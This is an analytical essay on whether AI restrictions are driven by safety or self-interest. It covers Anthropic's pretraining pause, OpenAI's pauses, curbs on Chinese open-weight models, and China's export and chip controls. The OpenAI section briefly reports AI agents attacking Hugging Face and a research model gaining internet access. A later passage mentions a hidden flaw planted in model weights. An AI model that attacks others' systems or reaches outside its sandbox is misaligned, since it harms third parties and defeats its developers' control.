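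Lifland's team modeled the six-week delay and found that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company starts training later but with better methods. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland thinks this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

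A small gain in safety can still require a large sacrifice, and motive should be judged by the sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed the improvement in its latest Gemini model to AI's own contributions, so Anthropic's competitors were clearly not waiting.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators could help if Anthropic let them publish its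 original schedule.

The timing of the announcement weakens the suspicion that Anthropic delayed training to help sell its shares. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. If the delay had been meant to sell shares, Anthropic would have advertised it before the sale. The delay could still be a way to impress Congress, since Amodei asked for legislation in the same essay. But he didn't make the delay conditional on getting that legislation, so Anthropic had met most of Sacks's demands, though not his demand that it ask for nothing.

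The delay serves both safety and commercial purposes. Amodei said it would give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. Protecting the weights keeps them from terrorists and spies, and it also protects the company's most valuable property. Better alignment has some commercial value too, but a company interested only in winning would more likely work on it without delaying the next model.

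A sincere company might still refuse to do more alone. RogerDearnaley, another reader of the LessWrong post, gives an example in which things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds advanced AI first and 60 percent if somebody else does. If Anthropic stopped by itself, the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 40 percent. But every company can put flattering numbers into this calculation. If OpenAI believes the reverse, neither company will stop, and both could honestly say they kept going for the sake of safety. The example also treats the speed of the race as fixed, although Anthropic's presence at the front helps make it fast.

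A clearer test will come in January, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. If the company extends it while a competitor is pulling ahead, that will be good evidence of a safety motive. If training starts on schedule, observers will learn little unless Anthropic or its evaluators say what standard the model's security and alignment had to meet.

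### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work twice in the same period. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that it also added security controls. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

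OpenAI's pauses look good on threat response. The company stopped work after learning that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, even though its rivalry with Anthropic and Google hadn't eased. The pauses restricted only OpenAI, so a wish to hold others back can't explain them.

Ordinary self-protection, however, can explain the pauses. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, so it would want to fix the problem even if it didn't care about anyone else's safety. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI takes its own accidents seriously, but much weaker evidence about why Altman endorsed a slowdown for the whole industry. OpenAI also released its GPT-6 Astra model in early September, between the two pauses.

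Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case. A schedule fixed in advance would also be better evidence of motive, because a company would have to keep to it even when slowing down was inconvenient, whereas a company that chooses when to pause can do so when it has little to lose.

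Employees also complicate the question of motive, because people within a company may want restrictions for different reasons. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Executives who then endorsed pacing may have shared the employees' fears or wanted to keep them from resigning.

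### Distillation and Chinese open-weight models

The dispute over self-interest is sharpest when restrictions target a cheaper product. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls, saying that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. By September there were also reports that the US might restrict the Chinese open-weight models themselves.

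The opponents of those restrictions are easier to identify than their supporters in the government. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the idea of treating the models as stolen goods. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes his warning that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed restrictions, according to the Global Times. China's commerce ministry said the accusations of distillation had no factual or legal basis. After the September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

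Most of these objectors had something to lose. American start-ups use Chinese models because they are cheap and good, and Sacks named two companies, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, that had built on a Chinese model called Kimi K2.5. The objectors could still be right. Sacks pointed out that a company can run an open model on its own computers without sending any data to China, which addresses one of the common security worries about Chinese software.

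Action against distillation itself is fairly easy to defend. According to The Decoder's account of the 2028 paper, Chinese laboratories used thousands of fake accounts to collect the answers of American models. Any business would try to stop that. There is also a safety argument, because a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its developer's filters. But the commercial reason is enough to explain Anthropic's opposition to distillation, so that opposition is almost no evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

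With restrictions on finished models, by contrast, an observer can check whether similar models are treated alike. A model that can help a terrorist with a virus is equally dangerous whether it comes from Hangzhou or California. A safety rule would therefore set the same capability limit for all open-weight models, including those published by OpenAI and Nvidia as well as Chinese ones. A rule based on stolen property would cover Chinese copies but not equally capable American open-weight models, or equally dangerous Chinese models that were trained honestly.

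Products built on Kimi K2.5 would be an awkward case for any rule based on nationality. Thinking Machines and Cursor took the Chinese model's weights and trained them further on their own data. If officials banned the original but allowed the American versions, they would be treating nearly identical models differently, unless the extra training had removed whatever made the original dangerous. A hidden flaw planted by a Chinese developer would be a legitimate safety reason to worry about a model's origin, but it might survive the extra training, so it would count against the American versions too.

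Anthropic had defended Fable 5 in June by comparing it in this way to Kimi K2.7 and other models. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also protect a Chinese model from restrictions whenever an equally capable American one stayed on the market.

Like treatment is a harder test for the US government than for Anthropic, however. A capability limit on all open-weight models would hurt American companies that publish them, so a government that adopted one would be giving something up. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it could support an even-handed limit that removed competitors without hurting its own business. Australia could similarly have banned goldfish without hurting its salmon farmers.

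## China's own restrictions on AI technology

China restricts AI technology too, although its government has complained since 2022 that Washington uses security as a cover for staying ahead. In October 2026 it proposed limits on what Chinese companies can send abroad, and since 2025 it has discouraged or blocked purchases of some American chips. If the details of American rules are evidence of American motives, the details of Chinese rules are evidence of China's.

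### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The draft would ban exports of technology for AI systems that write malicious code and keep altering it. Companies would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), the spokesperson said attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure and warned of the harm if non-state or malicious actors obtained them. The spokesperson also said that China wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that the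 revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

The draft also covers many systems that have nothing to do with hacking. Rong (2026) explains in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the draft would restrict the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. It would also restrict AI agents that can reliably plan 20 steps ahead, use 200 outside tools, or work in teams of 60.

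Whether a company needs a licence depends on how a restricted model reaches foreigners.

| How foreigners get the model | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Nothing |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Nothing |
| By downloading weights that the developer publishes later | An automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Often an automatic licence |
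| By installing a privately supplied copy on their own servers | An ordinary licence |

Some duties began at once. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They have to name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also covers deals already under way. Registering is much less onerous than getting a licence, and it would help the government learn who is buying what, whatever it plans to do with the information.

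### How well the draft fits a fear of misuse

The ban on exporting malicious-code technology matches the danger the ministry named, but a government that wanted to keep good cyberweapons for itself would ban the same exports. The draft also doesn't stop anyone from building these systems in China. The omission may only reflect the limits of export law, as it did when the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's models. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos both worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions.

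The exclusion of websites and programming interfaces makes sense for safety. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer, but it can do neither once it hands over a copy. The same exclusion also suits a government that wants Chinese companies to earn money abroad without giving away their technology, so it is weak evidence of the motive.

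The draft's treatment of open-weight models is much harder to explain by fear of misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Open-Source Model Reaches a New High in Parameters* (2026) describes as the most of any open model. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit but is closed. Under the draft, Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE on a Brazilian bank's servers, but anyone in Brazil, including criminals, could still download Kimi.

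The ministry can reasonably say that restricting Kimi K3 now would achieve nothing because nobody can withdraw it, but that reason doesn't apply to future models. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) confirms that developers who publish restricted models later will qualify for automatic licences, and the spokesperson said they could export almost as soon as they filed. A company could therefore publish a dangerous model for anyone to use more easily than it could sell a copy to one careful customer. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had the same gap.

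The limits on agents are also poorly matched to the danger of malicious code. An agent that books a complicated business trip might plan 20 steps and use many tools without being able to harm anyone, while one that finds flaws in hospital software might need only a few tools. The draft's restrictions on designs for three-dimensional AI chips and on voice recognition also have little to do with malicious code, although a government could use either technology for military or police work.

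Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says one clause of the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. The clause protects secrets, since a model can sometimes reveal its training data, and almost any government would want such a rule.

### How well it fits a wish to keep know-how at home

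The Manus case explains the draft better than any cyberattack does. Manus developed its AI agent in China and became famous in spring 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

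Rong thinks the Manus affair was a major cause of the new controls, which he reads as putting "technological sovereignty" first. The registration duty supports his reading, because its triggers include a transfer of ownership abroad and a change to foreign control, which is roughly what happened to Manus. Meta's ownership doesn't make an assistant that creates slides and books flights much more dangerous, but it does mean China loses a promising company.

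A government that wanted to keep know-how at home might still let developers publish weights. Weights let other people run a model and build on it, but they don't fully reveal how its developers chose the data or solved problems in training, and publishing them doesn't cause the developers to leave China. Free models also help Chinese companies win users abroad. But publishing still shares a lot of know-how, and American start-ups have built products on Chinese weights. So neither motive fully explains the open-weight exemption. It most likely exists because Chinese developers depend on open releases to compete, and the ministry says it consulted the main companies before it published the draft.

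Officials had considered stricter controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 on options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies consulted. The mild draft that followed is some evidence that China does not plan to hoard its best models, at least for now.

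Two other parts of the draft suggest that the aim is to stay ahead. The spokesperson promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, and the top-ten criterion would have a similar effect. A model that ranks eighth in the world this year and fifteenth next year would no longer meet the criterion, even though it would be just as dangerous. This resembles the American "sliding scale", which let rivals have technology once the United States had moved on to something more advanced.

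Delisting a technology can be justified on safety grounds, because restricting the Chinese version protects nobody if everyone can already get something equally dangerous elsewhere. If the ministry delists a technology because foreign laboratories have published an equivalent, the motive could therefore be either safety or dominance. But delisting it because Chinese laboratories have built something better and don't mind parting with the old version looks like a wish to keep a lead.

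The same draft also controls solar technologies. Chinese companies lead the world in several of them, and efficient solar panels don't raise fears of terrorism. The ministry still justified the controls by national security, citing the use of solar cells in spacecraft and drones. An executive at a solar company told the Global Times more plainly that the catalogue opens up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. If the ministry gives a security reason even where the commercial interest is this obvious, its security reason for restricting AI agents is weak evidence of its motive. The draft's ban on certain technology for handling dangerous microbes is much more plausible as a safety measure.

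A wish to keep companies and know-how in China explains more of the AI clauses than a fear of misuse does. The fear is probably real too, since the malicious-code ban would be an odd cover for the other clauses. But removing that ban from the draft would not affect the rules on ordinary models and agents.

### Controls that China has already traded away

Beijing hasn't yet offered to drop the October proposals in return for anything, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would trade them away. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) notes that the proposals followed Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where the two governments had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the truce was. A government can also publish a draft partly to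 have something to give up later.

China did trade away some earlier controls, including the broad restrictions it announced in October 2025 on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The restrictions also covered some goods made outside China with Chinese materials. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains that officials would review each application involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the commerce ministry said that the materials might be diverted to the wrong users and also cited the American decision ten days earlier to extend its blacklist to subsidiaries.

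Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* reports that China suspended these controls for a year from 7 November, pending further talks, after the two presidents met. The risk of diversion was presumably the same as in October. Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries three days later. Each government had called its own restriction a matter of national security, but each suspended it in exchange for the other's suspension. This willingness to trade counts equally against both governments' claims. However, the Chinese ministry had said openly that it was partly retaliating, and a restriction meant as retaliation should end when the provocation does.

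### Limits on buying Nvidia chips

In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

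In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete would have to remove any foreign chips.

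The security explanation for these decisions is stronger than Nvidia's denial suggests. The company would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, and outsiders can't easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. A bill before Congress would have required location checks. The United States keeps Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks because of similar fears, though it hasn't shown the public a backdoor. The American commerce secretary had also just said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave China reason to worry about an American supplier even without finding a backdoor.

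But the regulator published no evidence of a flaw and never said what evidence would clear Nvidia. Officials concentrated on new purchases, although data centres across China already ran on older Nvidia chips, which could have hidden the same kind of device. The 30 percent threshold looks like a way to limit waste, since a backdoor is equally dangerous however much of the data centre has been built. Reuters reported, however, that officials would consider the more advanced projects case by case.

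Beijing may have wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and the timing supports this industrial explanation. According to the Financial Times, regulators asked Chinese chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's before acting against the RTX Pro 6000D. The regulators concluded that Chinese chips had become as good as the Nvidia chips that American rules still allowed into China. The comparison provides no evidence about backdoors, but an official would want it before pushing buyers towards domestic suppliers. A security official might also have asked for it, to find out whether the country could do without a product considered risky.

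China's handling of the H200 better distinguishes the two readings. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and Chinese manufacturers couldn't supply anything as good in large numbers. Chinese customs at first kept it out, but at the end of January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies. If officials had mainly feared backdoors in Nvidia's chips, they should have feared them in the H200 as well. Admitting the H200 while refusing the H20, which domestic chips could replace, made sense if they wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers without depriving Chinese AI developers of chips they needed.

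That is evidence for the industrial explanation, but it doesn't rule out fear of being cut off as a motive. A government that wants to be safe from an American embargo needs Chinese factories to have customers now, and it also needs good AI models in the meantime. It would therefore make the same choices as a government that only wanted Huawei to grow, because building up domestic industry is also a security policy for a country that depends on its rival's chips. The backdoor explanation is weaker, at least as an account of the whole policy.

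This policy hurts Chinese developers. Zheng (2026), in *WAIC Watch*, quotes an executive at the chipmaker MetaX who said in July that a shortage of computing power still held back Chinese model developers. Zheng found at least eight exhibitors at a Shanghai conference showing systems that link many weaker chips so that they work much like one large computer. These systems partly make up for the weaker chips. Still, a government that cared only about having the best models this year would have let its companies buy every Nvidia chip they could get.

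### Exclusive blocs

China's diplomats have condemned restrictions like these for years. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later Xi called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", the same month his officials were discussing how to limit foreign access to Chinese models. On 21 October 2026, five days after publishing its draft, the ministry condemned American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

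These statements are less hypocritical than the dates make them look. The October draft names no country, doesn't restrict websites or apps, and lets developers keep publishing weights. An American can use nearly any Chinese model, while a Chinese company can't legally import Nvidia's best chips. Judging by the rules themselves, China is restricting others less than the United States is.

China has less advanced AI to withhold than the United States. Its models are mostly behind the American ones and win customers by being cheap and open, so openness suits its commercial interests. Rare earths and solar manufacturing, where China is ahead, are a better comparison. There it has imposed or proposed controls on advanced technology and even claimed authority over goods made in other countries, as the United States does with chips. The difference between the two governments' AI rules may therefore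 have more to do with who is ahead than with their principles.

The draft also contains the beginning of a bloc. The spokesperson promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, for joint projects or for building up their own AI. Joining doesn't make a country better at guarding a dangerous model. If any country can join on published terms, the arrangement is still fairer than the American diffusion rule, which gave Poland no way to reach the top tier, but it is much the same if Beijing chooses the members.

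Applying the tests to both sides changes the assessment of China more than that of the United States. Beijing restricts technology for the same mix of reasons it condemns in Washington, so its accusations are poor evidence of American motives. The argument against the American controls rests instead on American speeches, performance limits and revenue shares, and the Manus case doesn't weaken that evidence. The comparison also suggests that neither government is unusually cynical, because each behaves as one would expect of a large state that fears the other.

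### Why each side trusts its own motives

Global Times explains the October draft by quoting Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who says that China is protecting its rights and keeping technology exports orderly. In the same article, he says that "certain countries" interfere with scientific exchange and restrict Chinese research. American officials also criticize other countries' restrictions while their own government imposes them. When China announced its rare-earth controls in 2025, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them a "global supply chain power grab", although the United States had been tightening chip controls for three years.

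Psychologists have measured a similar habit in ordinary people. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (PNAS, 2014), Waytz, Young and Ginges report five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They asked people how far each side in a conflict acted out of love for its own group and how far out of hatred for the other. Democrats and Republicans, like Israelis and Palestinians, said that their own side acted more out of love than hate and that the other side acted more out of hate than love.

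In one of the Israeli studies, the bias also strengthened beliefs and intentions that make a conflict harder to settle. In the last study, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. This reduced both the bias and its consequences, which suggests that people knew more about their opponents than they usually used.

Paying people for accuracy about motives is difficult because nobody has a record of the true ones. The obvious standard is what members of the other party report about themselves, but a person can learn to predict those reports without believing them. Likewise, an American analyst could predict perfectly that Chinese officials will call their controls defensive and still think the officials are wrong.

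The results apply only partly to governments, because the participants were members of the public judging political and armed conflicts, and love and hate are not the same as safety and dominance. Governments also employ analysts whose job is to be right about foreign countries, which should work somewhat like the payment. But officials often face the opposite incentive, since one who wrongly trusts a rival may lose a career, while one who is too suspicious seldom suffers for it, partly because a suspicious policy makes the rival behave worse and so seems justified. The bias also doesn't show which side is mistaken, since each government could be right about the other's motives and wrong only about its own.

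An easy precaution is to describe a restriction without naming the country and then ask what motive it suggests. For example, a government might limit exports of its most advanced AI technology on grounds of national security, relax the limits on each item once it has something better, and give its partners easier terms. The tests don't depend on which government it is, though most people would want to know before they answered.
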